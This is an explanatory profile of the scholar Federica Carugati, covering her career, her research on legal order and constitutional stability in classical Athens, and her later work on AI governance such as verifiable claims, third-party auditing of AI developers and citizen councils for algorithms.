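# Federica Carugati: from ancient Athenian institutions to AI governance at King's College London

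## Education, academic posts and present role

Federica Carugati is Senior Lecturer in History and Political Economy at King's College London. She mainly studies classical Athens, particularly how the Athenians made law, kept order and sustained a democracy with very little of the machinery that modern states rely on. She trained in philosophy and then in classics and political science. Before moving to London, she worked at two American research centres, the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University and the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford. A small part of her published work deals with AI.

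### The field and its main case

In Carugati's field, an institution is a lasting set of rules and practices, formal or informal, that shapes how people behave towards one another. It need not have a building or a staff. A court is an institution, and so is a habit of lending that people can count on without a statute requiring it. In Athens, for example, friends and neighbours made each other loans in times of need without asking for interest or security, according to *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens*.

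Historical political economy is the study of how politics and economies shaped each other in the past, using social science tools such as formal models of incentives, statistics and the systematic comparison of cases. For example, the richest men in a city might stand to gain by overthrowing its constitution, but leave it alone for eighty years. A narrative historian might tell the story of those years, while a historical political economist would also ask what made leaving it alone the better choice for them, and whether the same thing would work elsewhere.

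One reason to study ancient Athens is that research on how democracies survive and collapse draws mostly on recent cases. In *When Democracy Breaks*, Carugati and Ober summarise the usual findings: democracies tend to break down after military coups, where inequality is high, under presidential systems or where the country has an authoritarian past, and they tend to last where there is economic growth, a strong state and a robust rule of law. Athens had no strong state in the modern sense, so it helps test whether a strong state belongs on that list. An abstract on the Athenian rule of law in the 2016 conference programme of the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics (SIOE, 2016) similarly argues that studying Athens widens the range of evidence, because its institutions differed a good deal from modern ones, and that a well-documented old case lets scholars observe how institutions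 change. Those differences also make it harder to apply lessons from Athens to a country of fifty million people.

Carugati and Ober date the Athenian democracy from 508 to 322 BCE. It began with a popular uprising and the reforms of the statesman Cleisthenes, and it ended when Macedon defeated the city. Oligarchs seized power in 411 and 404, but the democrats soon took it back each time. Citizens voted on laws and policy in person in an open assembly, rather than through elected representatives. Only adult men of Athenian descent could vote, which excluded women, enslaved people and resident foreigners.

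The Athenians also relied heavily on sortition, choosing office-holders, jurors or council members by lot. *Social Norms in the Courts of Ancient Athens* reports that hundreds of citizens a year served as unpaid officials chosen this way. A lottery gives a farmer the same chance of office as a famous speaker, and nobody can win it by spending money or making promises. It also takes no account of skill, which the Athenians seem to have understood, since they still elected their generals.

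### Bologna and Stanford

Carugati earned a BA in December 2005 and an MA in March 2009, both in philosophy and summa cum laude, from the University of Bologna. These dates come from her CV (Carugati, 2023), last updated in August 2023, which is the most detailed account of her career. She first went to Stanford before finishing the MA, as a visiting student in political science from January to July 2008.

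She then entered a joint programme at Stanford, earning a PhD in classics and an MA in political science in 2015. The subtitle of her dissertation, which Stanford Classics lists as *In Law We Trust Each Other*, names the legal institutions of classical Athens, the stability of its democracy and its economic development. She returned to nearly the same topics in her later research, including her first book, *Creating a Constitution: Law, Democracy, and Growth in Ancient Athens* (2019).

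As a graduate student, she worked in 2011–12 on ORBIS, a Stanford computer model of travel and transport across the Roman world. She spent the summer of 2012 in Cape Town as an intern at the Legal Resources Centre, a public-interest law organisation. The next summer she was a data management consultant in Sierra Leone for Timap for Justice, which provides paralegals to people who have little access to lawyers. Throughout her scholarship she returns to the question of how people get disputes settled where the official legal system is limited, and both summer jobs involved the practical side of that question.

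Neither her CV nor the Stanford list names her supervisors, but her publications show that she worked repeatedly with the same few people.

In November 2015 Carugati took part in *Ancient Greek History and Contemporary Social Science*, a University of Edinburgh conference on applying social-science methods to Greek history. It brought together historians of Greece and social scientists interested in the Greeks. Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of classics and political science who has spent much of his career on such work, organised it with three Edinburgh colleagues. Carugati has since written two articles and a book chapter with Ober, and in May 2023 she helped organise a Stanford symposium in his honour.

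Barry Weingast is a political scientist at Stanford and a senior fellow at its Hoover Institution, known for work on why rulers and factions obey constitutional limits when they could gain by breaking them. He is Carugati's most frequent co-author, with five of the articles and chapters on her 2023 CV. One of these came out of the Edinburgh conference. In it, according to the abstract reprinted in *Carugati @Ostrom_Workshop and Weingast on Decision-Making in the Athenian Law-Courts* (2016), they question the "mass and elite" model of Athenian litigation, in which elite speakers compete in court for the favour of ordinary citizens, whose ideals limit the competition. The model goes back to a book by Ober, so members of this close circle do dispute one another's work.

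The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield co-wrote a 2015 article on legal order in Athens with Carugati and Weingast. A later reprint lists her as professor of law and of strategic management at the University of Toronto, and director of its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society.

### Indiana and the question of law

Carugati moved to Indiana University in Bloomington in 2015, having turned down a Max Weber Fellowship at the European University Institute for the same year. According to her King's College London staff page, she was associate director of the Ostrom Workshop from 2015 to 2018. According to her CV, she was a postdoctoral visiting fellow for the first year, then both associate director and visiting assistant professor of political science and law from 2016 to 2018. The CV is probably the better guide, as the staff page looks like a shortened version of it.

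The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded the Workshop in 1973. Elinor Ostrom later won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on the commons, which are shared resources such as forests, fisheries and irrigation water. She found that the users of such a resource often make and enforce their own rules, with no owner or government in charge. The American Academy of Political and Social Science, in *About Elinor Ostrom*, describes the Workshop as a supportive centre for long-term, interdisciplinary policy projects. Talks in the Ostrom Workshop's *Past Research Series* have covered Andean peatlands, forest governance in Bolivia, campaign contributions in the United States, and whether data counts as a shared resource, with AI as the test case.

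Carugati's work on Athenian law was a natural fit, because the Athenians also had to get people to follow rules without much of a government to enforce them. At the law school she taught a course called "Comparative Law: Law Without the State". For the political science department she taught an undergraduate course on making democracy work and a postgraduate one on institutional analysis. From 2016 to 2018 she also advised on constitutional reform in Myanmar with the law school's Center for Constitutional Democracy.

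All this could leave the impression that she is a lawyer by training. She lists four degrees, and none of them is in law.

Stanford University's *Federica Carugati / Political Theory Workshop* (2023), the notice for a talk she gave that February, lists the same four. Her legal expertise comes from her research on Athenian law, some of it published in law journals, and from teaching law students at Indiana.

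### The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences

In 2018 Carugati returned to Stanford as a program director at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). The Center hosts social scientists and scholars from neighbouring fields for residential fellowships, typically a year long, and runs its own interdisciplinary projects. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Federica Carugati* page, the projects she managed included an effort to develop a new moral political economy, one on the future of work, and one on the ethics and governance of AI.

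Margaret Levi, a political scientist who studies why citizens trust and obey governments, directed the Center in those years and co-wrote *A Moral Political Economy* (2021) with Carugati.

Carugati seems to have started working on AI through this job. Her CV lists nothing on the subject before 2018. In October 2018 she was a collaborator on a $25,000 seed grant to study how machine carers would affect home care. She took a Stanford continuing-education course on the ethics of technological disruption in the winter of 2019, and another the following winter on statistics for AI, machine learning and data science. In 2020 she co-wrote, with many others, a report on how AI developers could back up their claims, and wrote an article for *WIRED* on regulating algorithms.

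For the moral political economy project, her CV lists $100,000 from the Hewlett Foundation in December 2018 and $50,000 from the Ford Foundation in May 2019, again as a collaborator. Together, these grants are six times the size of the AI grant. Grants are a rough measure of attention, but her publications also suggest that she focused more on moral political economy than on AI.

### King's College London

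Carugati joined King's as a lecturer in September 2020 and became a senior lecturer in July 2023. On her CV, she translates these British titles as assistant professor and associate professor with tenure. King's still listed her as a senior lecturer in December 2025.

Carugati belongs to the Department of Political Economy at King's College London and directs its undergraduate degree in history and political economy. She helped build the degree, and King's gave her a recognition award for that work. Her staff page lists three courses: an undergraduate course on the world economy and its history, another on the issues and methods of history and political economy, and a postgraduate course on institutions and economic development.

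In London, Carugati began working with Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder who writes about co-operatives and how online communities govern themselves. They won their first joint grant in December 2020 and have since worked on a database of past practices of collective government. She also received grants for smaller projects of her own, including £10,000 from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust in 2021 for research on participation, and £5,000 in 2022 for a study of how ancient Greek states learned as organisations.

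Since 2024 she has also been secretary of SIOE. Founded in 1997, the society promotes theoretical and empirical research on how organisations and institutions behave, according to King's College London's *New role for King's academic with leading institution* (2024). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach announced in *New SIOE Secretary* that she would succeed Giorgio Zanarone for a three-year term, and the society introduced her in the role at its Chicago conference that June. She had sat on its board from 2020 to 2023, and in 2021 she chaired the committee for its dissertation prize, named after the economist Ronald Coase.

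On her staff page, Carugati lists two connected research interests. She studies the development of political, legal and economic institutions in what she calls "pre-modern, citizen-centered governments", and what the rise, design and breakdown of those institutions can teach people who build institutions now. Her stated interests do not include AI. She offers to supervise doctoral students in historical political economy and in institutional analysis and development.

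## Law and constitution in ancient Athens

Carugati's work on Athens deals mostly with how the city enforced its laws with so few officials and why its constitution lasted about eighty years after collapsing twice in a decade. In both cases, she argues that people uphold the rules because they expect enough others to do the same.

### Enforcing law without a police force

"Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens" (2015), by Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast, addresses the first puzzle. They tested a view that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people can live together peacefully only if they hand their individual powers to an all-powerful government. In a summary for OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, they write that social scientists today accept that small or homogeneous groups can cooperate without an outside enforcer, but tend to assume that large,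 mixed societies need a centralised state. People who build institutions in developing countries often assume the same.

Ancient Athens had about 250,000 inhabitants on a territory slightly smaller than Luxembourg, with no public prosecutors, expert judges, professional lawyers or organised police. Yet for nearly two centuries it was orderly, stable and rich. If that description is right, Athens shows that a society of this size can have order and growth without a centralised state, though one case leaves open how often such an arrangement would work.

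Athens relied on decentralised enforcement, in which private citizens act together to uphold the law. The victim prosecuted private wrongs, and any citizen who wished could bring the charge for many public offences. Each year 6,000 men swore the jurors' oath, and a lottery assigned them to panels of usually 201 to 501 members. They listened to both sides and voted by secret ballot without discussing the case, and their decision was final. A man who won a private suit generally had to collect the money himself. Carugati (2014), in *What Is the Rule of Law Good For?* (*Buffalo Law Review*), quotes the orator Demosthenes, who told a jury that if one of them was wronged and cried out, the laws would not run to his side, because they were only writing and drew their strength from the citizens who backed them.

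Getting citizens to act together is the hard part. Suppose two neighbours want to punish a man who keeps moving their boundary stones, and will succeed only if both act. Each loses 1 by acting and gains 3 if they succeed. The table shows the result for the first neighbour; the second faces the same choice.

| | The other acts | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

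If both act, neither gains by dropping out. But if both stay at home, neither gains by going out alone, so they can get stuck at home even though both would prefer to act. Each neighbour's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If the first thinks the second will act with probability *p*, acting is worth 3*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one third. The problem gets worse as more people are needed. If success depended on ten other people, each deciding independently, each would have to be about 90 per cent likely to act before it was worth joining in.

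A public court can change these expectations. When a large panel of ordinary citizens convicts someone in public, people learn that the conduct counts as wrong and that everyone else has learnt it too. Economists call this common knowledge. If a verdict raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.8, the average value of acting rises from −0.4 to 1.4, though what a neighbour stands to gain or lose is the same. But a neighbour who gained less than 1 from success would stay at home whatever he expected, so the three authors also argue that the rules had to benefit everyone whose help was needed to enforce them.

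All this requires fairly predictable verdicts, and historians disagree about whether Athens had them. The legal historian Adriaan Lanni argues that juries had wide discretion and judged case by case. In her first book, Carugati takes a middle position: jurors relied partly on statutes and partly on what they thought the average citizen would consider wrongdoing under those statutes. Harris (2022), in *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens*, a long and mostly hostile review of that book, agrees that verdicts were not ad hoc but objects that she never explains how jurors could have known what the average citizen thought. He says that the written charge limited them to deciding whether the defendant had broken a specific law, and that litigants appealed to earlier verdicts. This does little harm to the coordination argument, because if jurors followed statutes and precedents, citizens would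 have had an even clearer idea of what others would punish.

His point about officials is a bigger problem for her argument. Athens had magistrates who supervised its markets, its streets, the grain trade, and weights and measures. Harris says that Carugati overlooks most of them because she follows the historian Virginia Hunter, who claimed that Athenians settled most disputes without officials. He thinks Hunter's evidence does not support that claim. If he is right, Athens had more of a state than Carugati's argument allows and is a weaker test of Hobbes, though it still had nothing close to a modern police force.

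On OUPblog, the authors draw four lessons for countries that have struggled to build central institutions. Ordinary people should take part, and rules should be common knowledge. Everyone who helps enforce the rules should benefit from them, and new rules should stay close to existing norms until people accept the new institutions. The authors concede that this may be difficult because existing norms may conflict with human rights, for example on the equality of women, and the poorest people may not have time to take part. Private enforcement may also turn violent, which is more dangerous with automatic weapons and car bombs than with spears and clubs.

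In 2014, Carugati suggested Sierra Leone as a better comparison for Athens than the United States or Britain. Sierra Leone's constitution recognises unwritten customary law alongside statutes. Where the formal courts are remote, slow or corrupt, chiefs often settle disputes by custom. She argues that the average Sierra Leonean understands a chief's judgment more easily than the average Italian understands a ruling by Italy's high court. This supports the idea that unwritten rules can be common knowledge. The comparison is less helpful on decentralised enforcement, because a paramount chief is an authority in his own right and, as she acknowledges, such authorities tend to be corrupt.

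### The crisis of 413 to 403 BCE

For the second puzzle, Carugati looks at the years when Athenian democracy broke down. In *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)*, Carugati and Ober (2023) trace the breakdown to the Peloponnesian War against Sparta. In 415 the Assembly voted to send a huge expedition to Sicily. By 413 Athens had lost the expedition, most of its navy and perhaps ten thousand men.

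The rich had paid for much of the war and now feared that the Assembly would take far more, since nothing limited what it could take. Alcibiades, a general who had defected to Sparta, promised to bring Persian money to Athens if it became an oligarchy. Oligarchs murdered leading democrats, and the terror made their faction look bigger than it was. In 411 an advisory board recommended lifting the *graphe paranomon*, a procedure that let any citizen indict a proposal as unlawful. The Assembly met outside the city, with the upper classes overrepresented, and handed power to four hundred oligarchs.

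The Four Hundred lasted about four months. The rowers of the Athenian fleet at Samos refused to recognise them and set up a democratic government in exile. A broader oligarchy, the Five Thousand, followed. It was open to men who could afford heavy infantry armour. By 409 the democracy was back, but it fell again when Athens surrendered in 404. The Spartan general Lysander surrounded an assembly with soldiers, and it appointed thirty Athenian aristocrats who sympathised with Sparta. The Thirty executed rich citizens and foreigners for their property, drove many others into exile and killed the population of the town of Eleusis. Exiled democrats seized the port of Piraeus and defeated the Thirty in battle, and a Spartan king, Pausanias, chose to negotiate a peace between the Athenian factions. The democracy returned in 403.

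Carugati and Ober argue that the defeats and the oligarchic plots were triggers, and that the underlying cause was a defect in the constitution, which left the Assembly unable to make credible promises. No other body could check its legislation, nobody systematically archived its decisions, and no clear rule settled which decision prevailed when two conflicted. In 427 it ordered the killing of every man in the rebel city of Mytilene, then reversed the order the next day. The ship carrying the second order arrived just in time. In 406 it broke existing law by condemning its generals without trial after the sea battle of Arginusae. One citizen tried to stop it with a *graphe paranomon*, but withdrew when threatened with prosecution himself. Rich Athenians therefore had little reason to believe any promise by the Assembly to limit their taxes.

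Harris doubts that the problem was so serious. Fifth-century Athenians swore oaths to their allies and wrote entrenchment clauses into decrees to make them harder to reverse, and he considers the trial of the generals an exception. He also objects that in the book Carugati blames the lost war on the Assembly's unreliability without showing how this unreliability led to the disaster in Sicily or to the desertion of more than 20,000 slaves.

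Carugati and Ober's chapter came out a year after the review and does not mention it, but their version of the argument is easier to defend. In a note, they accept that entrenchment clauses dealt with the problem in some areas, notably foreign policy. They also use the defect mainly to explain why the democracy fell rather than why Athens lost the war, and a rich Athenian could have feared the next war tax even while trusting the city to keep a treaty.

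### Patrios politeia and the new constitution

In *Creating a Constitution*, Carugati (2019) argues that the reforms made around the end of this crisis amounted to a constitution, though the Athenians never wrote a single document with that name. She calls it self-enforcing, meaning that it lasted because each of the main groups did better by keeping it than by breaking it.

Carugati's explanation begins with the slogan *patrios politeia*, the constitution of the fathers, which both democrats and oligarchs claimed to defend throughout the crisis. The phrase was vague enough to suit either side. In *Institutional Change and the Roots of the Athenian Rule of Law*, she argues that the Athenians came to understand it as a commitment to the city's laws. They had seen the Assembly vote itself out of existence, and then two oligarchies ignore the terms on which they had taken power. Carugati and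 Ober describe the resulting consensus as a minimal one, in which people with very different ideas of a good society could agree on how to make new rules and on respecting laws that protected citizens' persons, property and dignity.

This is probably the weakest step in the argument. As Harris points out, Carugati admits there is little evidence for the debate. The reforms are much better documented, but they don't prove that people shared a belief in legality. Two exhausted factions, pressed by a Spartan king to settle, might have agreed to the same rules without that belief.

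After the restoration, the Athenians distinguished laws, which were general, from decrees, which dealt with particular cases. The Assembly could still pass decrees, but these could not contradict a law. Only the *nomothetai*, or lawmakers, could pass laws, and only the Assembly could convene them. New laws also had to fit with the existing ones, which the Athenians collected and republished between 410 and 399. According to a recent reconstruction by the historian Mirko Canevaro, a new law had to pass through four institutions and seven stages, which included public display of the proposal and the repeal of any law that contradicted it. Politicians could not easily manipulate all of these at once.

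The rich gained some protection against sudden confiscation, and ordinary citizens kept their votes and their places on juries and the Council. The rules also made violations easier to see. Carugati compares this with Weingast's account of England after the revolution of 1688, in which the Bill of Rights set out which actions the two rival parties, the Whigs and the Tories, should resist together. In Athens, a decree that contradicted a published law gave every citizen the same reason to object, and any of them could do so through the *graphe paranomon*.

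Harris accepts Carugati's choice of sources for the new lawmaking procedure, but says she doesn't explain how the procedure made promises more credible. He thinks the Athenians mainly wanted stable laws that did not contradict each other. The two aims seem nearly the same, since a law that is hard to change is a more believable promise.

Harris makes a better point about what Carugati leaves out. The settlement of 403 included an amnesty, and Harris says that her book wrongly denies that it was a promise not to pursue past wrongs. She therefore ignores the *paragraphe*, a procedure that protected former oligarchs against political vendettas in the courts. She also neglects the restored democracy's decision to repay a loan that the Thirty had taken from Sparta. These omissions weaken the book as history, but both facts would have helped her argument, because a democracy that protects its former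 enemies and repays their debts shows that it keeps its promises. In their later chapter, Carugati and Ober describe the amnesty as a ban on prosecuting people who had collaborated with the oligarchs, which seems closer to Harris's reading.

Scholars also disagree about how new any of this was. Harris argues that fifth-century Athens already had equality before the law, accountable officials, accessible courts and fair procedure. The economists Fleck and Hanssen, in *Engineering the Rule of Law in Ancient Athens*, argue that the city built the rule of law only in the fourth century, and that in the fifth it even dismantled checks that might have led to it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because a city can hold its officials to account and still have no reliable way to stop its Assembly from overriding the law.

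Harris is a long-standing participant in these debates, and he often cites his own work against Carugati. Scholars closer to political science seem to have liked the book more, judging by the publisher's page for *Creating a Constitution*. Hanssen praises its use of the social sciences there, and Melissa Schwartzberg, whose research on entrenchment clauses Carugati and Ober cite, calls it historically well grounded. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so the comments count for less than a full review. Mark Fisher of Georgetown University reviewed the book in a piece also titled *Creating a Constitution* (2020), which the American Political Science Association published among its reviews of political theory.

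The best evidence that the reforms worked is that the democracy then survived several of the old triggers. Athens lost the Social War of 357–355 and a major battle against Macedon at Chaeronea in 338, and Plato, Aristotle and Isocrates all wrote influential criticisms of democracy in these years. Yet as Carugati and Ober point out, the democracy lasted until the Macedonian conquest. This may also be because two brutal oligarchies had discredited the main alternative and the city no longer had its empire. With only one city and one set of reforms, it is hard to separate these causes.

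### Prosperity after the empire

Finally, Carugati argues that stability made economic recovery possible. Athens could no longer collect tribute from an empire, so it had to attract trade. In the 2014 article, she identifies Piraeus as the city's most important potential source of revenue. The Athenians rebuilt the dockyards and the Long Walls, put coin testers in the markets to catch counterfeits, and set up special courts for commercial disputes. Carugati adds that these investments made another civil war less likely, because everyone now had more to lose.

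Carugati and Ober collect several estimates of economic performance. Total consumption grew by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent a year, compared with 0.5 per cent in Holland. Consumption per person grew by 0.15 per cent a year, which would have made the average Athenian about 13 per cent better off after eighty years. The equivalent rate was 0.2 per cent in Holland and 0.1 per cent in Rome. They also report fairly low inequality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, was 0.38 for income, 0.44 for land and 0.708 for wealth. The income figure includes slaves and resident foreigners.

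These are good figures by pre-industrial standards, but they are not split into before and after 403, which is the comparison needed to support the argument. The growth in total consumption also cannot simply describe the change from the height of the empire to the late democracy, because the authors estimate that the population fell from about 350,000 in the mid-fifth century to perhaps 250,000 in the later fourth.

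Harris disputes the causal claim, saying that Carugati shows how the city raised money from the rich, but not how its institutions helped people invest and make a profit. She leaves out property rights and the rules on security for loans, and doesn't ask how much Athens gained from growth across the eastern Mediterranean. The last omission matters most, since a city can prosper simply because its customers are getting richer.

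Carugati also argues that the courts allowed new policies without upsetting political stability. In the book, she uses a model of voters' preferences to show how jurors might have decided an imaginary case about land grants to resident foreigners. Harris replies that the case could never have arisen, because Athens already made such grants by individual decree. He adds that the Council and the Assembly made policy, while jurors decided whether someone had broken the law. If he is right, most of her argument about the courts fails.

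To supply the missing comparison, Carugati compares Athens with Syracuse and Rome, and then estimates how the Athenian economy would have grown under an oligarchy. She concludes that oligarchs would have neglected Piraeus, because the Thirty were hostile to foreigners and traders, and critics of democracy such as Plato disliked ports. Harris calls the resulting numbers guesswork and points out that oligarchies in Corinth and Aegina developed their ports well. The Thirty held power for less than a year, during a civil war, so their rule is little evidence for a forecast even if, as she could reply, only the Athenian oligarchs matter here.

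Harris also questions the general theory. He thinks Carugati relies too much on an essay by Weingast and the economist Douglass North, who argued that England's revolution of 1688 secured property rights by giving power to a parliament of wealth-holders. He lists counterexamples such as seventeenth-century Poland and the eighteenth-century Dutch Republic. This objection applies mainly to the lessons for today, because even if the Athenian reforms did help the Athenian economy, a government that copied their logic could not count on growth.

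### Citizens and everyone else

Carugati and Ober estimate that about 30,000 of the 250,000 people in later fourth-century Athens, or 12 per cent, were citizens. The constitution was a bargain among these citizens that left out women, slaves and resident foreigners.

In *Democracy, Solidarity, and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Gowder (2014) studies Athens with political equality in mind. Carugati reports that he finds its law regular and public but not equally applied to everyone, so Athens had only a weak rule of law. She replies that political rights are only one kind of inclusion. After the civil war, the Athenians rejected proposals to give citizenship to foreigners and slaves who had fought for the democracy, but they opened their markets and law courts to merchants, resident foreigners and some slaves whose work the city needed. She sees the two policies as connected, because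 keeping citizenship closed protected a fragile peace among citizens while legal access kept trade going.

Carugati acknowledges that the motive was profit. She calls the arrangement "morally imperfect" but better than civil war and poverty. Harris disputes how new it was, since inscriptions show that foreigners could already use Athenian courts in the fifth century. The commercial courts may still have been an improvement because they brought cases to trial within a month.

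Carugati and Ober acknowledge that whatever protection slaves and foreigners had depended on the goodwill of citizens rather than on rights. This is to be expected of a self-enforcing constitution, which protects groups that can make trouble when others break the bargain. A group without that power gets only what the others find it useful to give. Excluding slaves and foreigners may even have helped the constitution last, because fewer groups had to agree. A modern constitution has to include the people Athens left out, which makes the agreement fairer but probably harder to reach.

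## Citizen control of technology and checks on AI developers

### Her route into AI governance

Carugati's work on Athens connects with her work on AI through the AI project she managed at CASBS and through Gillian Hadfield, her co-author on Athenian law, who also co-wrote the 2020 report on AI developers. Hadfield may have brought her into the report, or her job at CASBS may alone explain her involvement. These explanations are guesses, though both fit the dates.

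Carugati comes closest to explaining her move from Athens to technology governance in a short 2020 essay, *The Past and Future of Governance*. She describes puzzling over the common view that voters are lazy and ignorant because they know one vote hardly counts. The Athenians spent much of their lives in assemblies, councils and courts, and as far as she can tell they enjoyed it. Colleagues who study online communities told her they were seeing something similar, with people working to take part even without pay and among strangers. The essay doesn't mention AI, but it helps explain why she would expect ordinary people to be willing to govern technology.

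### Verifiable claims

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published principles for developing AI responsibly. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, argued that this was only a first step. The principles weren't binding, it was often unclear how to follow them, and outsiders had little means of checking whether a developer had done so. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that passengers trust airliners because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of manufacturers' publicity.

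They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. "We respect our users' privacy" is too vague to test. "No employee can open a user's messages without leaving a record" is a verifiable claim, because an outsider with access to the system could look for a counterexample. Such claims might also ease competition between developers, since a company that can check its rivals' safety work has less reason to skimp on its own. The authors admitted that nobody can verify some important claims, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

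Four of their ten recommendations concern institutions, and the other six concern software and hardware. Those six include keeping a trail of records for safety-critical systems and measuring exactly how much computing power a project uses.

Third-party auditing heads the list. Developers have good reasons to keep trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse a system private, but secrecy also lets them avoid scrutiny. An outside auditor can see this information under secure conditions and judge whether the developer's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues listed four forms that auditing could take:

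- an independent body audits developers, with government backing to police and punish them;
- government agencies do all the auditing themselves;
- a private expert organisation, or a group of them, does it;
- the developer audits itself and publishes some of the results.

When a company audits itself, no outside party checks its work. Somebody has to pay outside auditors, however, and the paper recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. It mentioned one possible answer, a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design the oversight that achieves them.

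Red teaming means staging an attack on a system to find its flaws before others do. It was routine in computer security, but few AI developers had the right expertise. The paper therefore suggested a community of red-teamers from different companies, which smaller developers could also use. It also warned that if everyone tests in the same way, they may all miss the same flaw.

Bounties involve the public by paying anyone who finds and reports a problem. Software firms already offered bounties for security bugs, and the authors wanted AI developers to try them for bias and safety problems. The comparison is imperfect because a biased AI system may have no ready fix. The authors thought such reports could still be worth paying for, since the developer could then warn its users.

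Incident sharing asks developers to publish cases in which their systems caused harm or could have done. Publishing embarrasses the company but helps others learn from the incident, so each company does best when its rivals publish and it does not. This makes the problem harder than that of the Athenian neighbours, who both wanted to act once each was sure the other would. The paper proposed anonymous reporting through a neutral third party, which reduces the risk of embarrassment but gives companies little incentive to report.

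Carugati is the 23rd of the report's 59 authors, and the only one who gave CASBS as an affiliation. Hadfield is sixth. According to the footnotes, the first five contributed equally and the others are listed roughly in order of contribution. Authors did writing, research or review for one or more sections, and some also gave ideas at a workshop in April 2019 or in later discussions. Except for the first five, authorship did not imply endorsement of every part. Carugati's position suggests a moderate contribution, but it doesn't show which ideas were hers.

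### Outside auditing in 2026

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report, also led *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), this time without Carugati or Hadfield. The report covers AI systems that are at most a year behind the best. Brundage and his colleagues want outside experts with deep access to private information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because testing only the finished product can miss the risks of a system that a company uses internally and never releases.

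They grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence each audit deserves. The best current practice reaches level one, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend level two, which requires more private information and a wider look at the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only at level four could an auditor rule out serious deception, and levels three and four were not yet feasible in January 2026. They also called for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

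By the end of the year, the American government was pressing for audits. In December 2026 officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). On this timetable, the companies will hire auditors before the standards are due. The deadlines are part of a nonbinding accord, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Of the four forms listed in 2020, the arrangement looks most like auditing by private experts, but without the backing of a government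 power to punish.

### A Moral Political Economy

Even a perfect audit does not settle who should decide what a system is for. Carugati and Margaret Levi took up that question in a book, with 63 pages of text, that came out of the moral political economy programme at CASBS. According to CASBS's *Moral Political Economy* page, the programme began in 2018 and grew to include more than 100 academics, journalists, officials and technologists, and one of its many working groups was on technology.

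In *A Moral Political Economy*, Carugati and Levi argue that every economy rests on moral and political choices, which people can remake. Each set of rules comes to look natural because its supporters present their preferences as facts about how people behave. Carugati and Levi call the present set neoliberalism, though they grant that the term is contested. It values freedom mainly as freedom from interference, especially government interference in business. They think it is failing partly because manufacturing has declined in many rich countries, along with the unions that gave workers a voice. They also blame its record, above all the way governments treated banks and ordinary people after the 2008 crash. Digital technology adds new worries about privacy, corporate power and the fairness of algorithms.

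Much of Carugati and Levi's argument depends on their view that people are social beings who want to belong to a group and often return what others do for them. People who cared only about their own interests would normally leave the work of cooperation to others. Carugati and Levi hope to build on this social nature with an "expanded community of fate", in which people make sacrifices for strangers who can never repay them. The Nazis used a German version of the phrase for a community defined by race, which is one reason Carugati and Levi insist on "expanded" and "inclusive".

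Cooperation needs institutions that sustain it, so the same person may behave selfishly under one set of rules and generously under another. This matters for technology because someone who never reads the terms of service might still take a seat on a public panel seriously. It doesn't show that panels would decide well, or that people would serve without pay, since Carugati notes in her essay that the Athenians were paid.

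Carugati and Levi also value freedom from domination, which means that nobody should live under another's unchecked power. This principle clearly applies to a company that alone decides what billions of people see. The political theorist Ugur Aytac writes in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* that their book defends citizen councils to govern or regulate algorithms. He cites pages 53 to 57 for the proposal and notes that it is brief.

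In 2020, Carugati published an opinion article in *WIRED*, "A Council of Citizens Should Regulate Algorithms". Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) cite the article in *Democratising AI* when they discuss representative deliberation. In this method, organisers use sortition to assemble a small group that resembles the affected population, and give it access to experts before it decides. They prefer this method to open consultation, where participants select themselves. They want people to accept that the process was fair and well considered, even if some dislike the result.

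Simons and Ghosh (2020) also proposed public control of technology companies, in the same year as Carugati. They argued in *Utilities for Democracy* that governments should regulate Facebook and Google as public utilities because their algorithms had become part of the infrastructure of public debate. Aytac counts them, too, as supporters of citizen councils.

### Audits and councils in a bail case

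An expert audit tests whether a claim is true, while a citizen council weighs conflicting interests. Suppose a court uses an algorithm to label each defendant's risk of missing trial as high or low, and jails the high-risk defendants until their trials. The developer claims that a high-risk label is equally reliable for two groups of defendants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
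| Would miss trial if released | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label, would miss trial | 400 | 160 |
| High-risk label, would attend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be attenders with a high-risk label | 20% | 5% |

An auditor could test the developer's claim against records from before the court began using the labels, because jailed defendants have no chance to miss their trials. The claim is true, because 80 per cent of high-risk labels are right in both groups. But a defendant who would have turned up for trial is four times as likely to go to jail in group A as in group B. Because the groups miss trials at different rates and the algorithm makes mistakes, no adjustment can make the labels equally reliable, wrongful jailings equally rare and missed risks equally rare in both groups at once.

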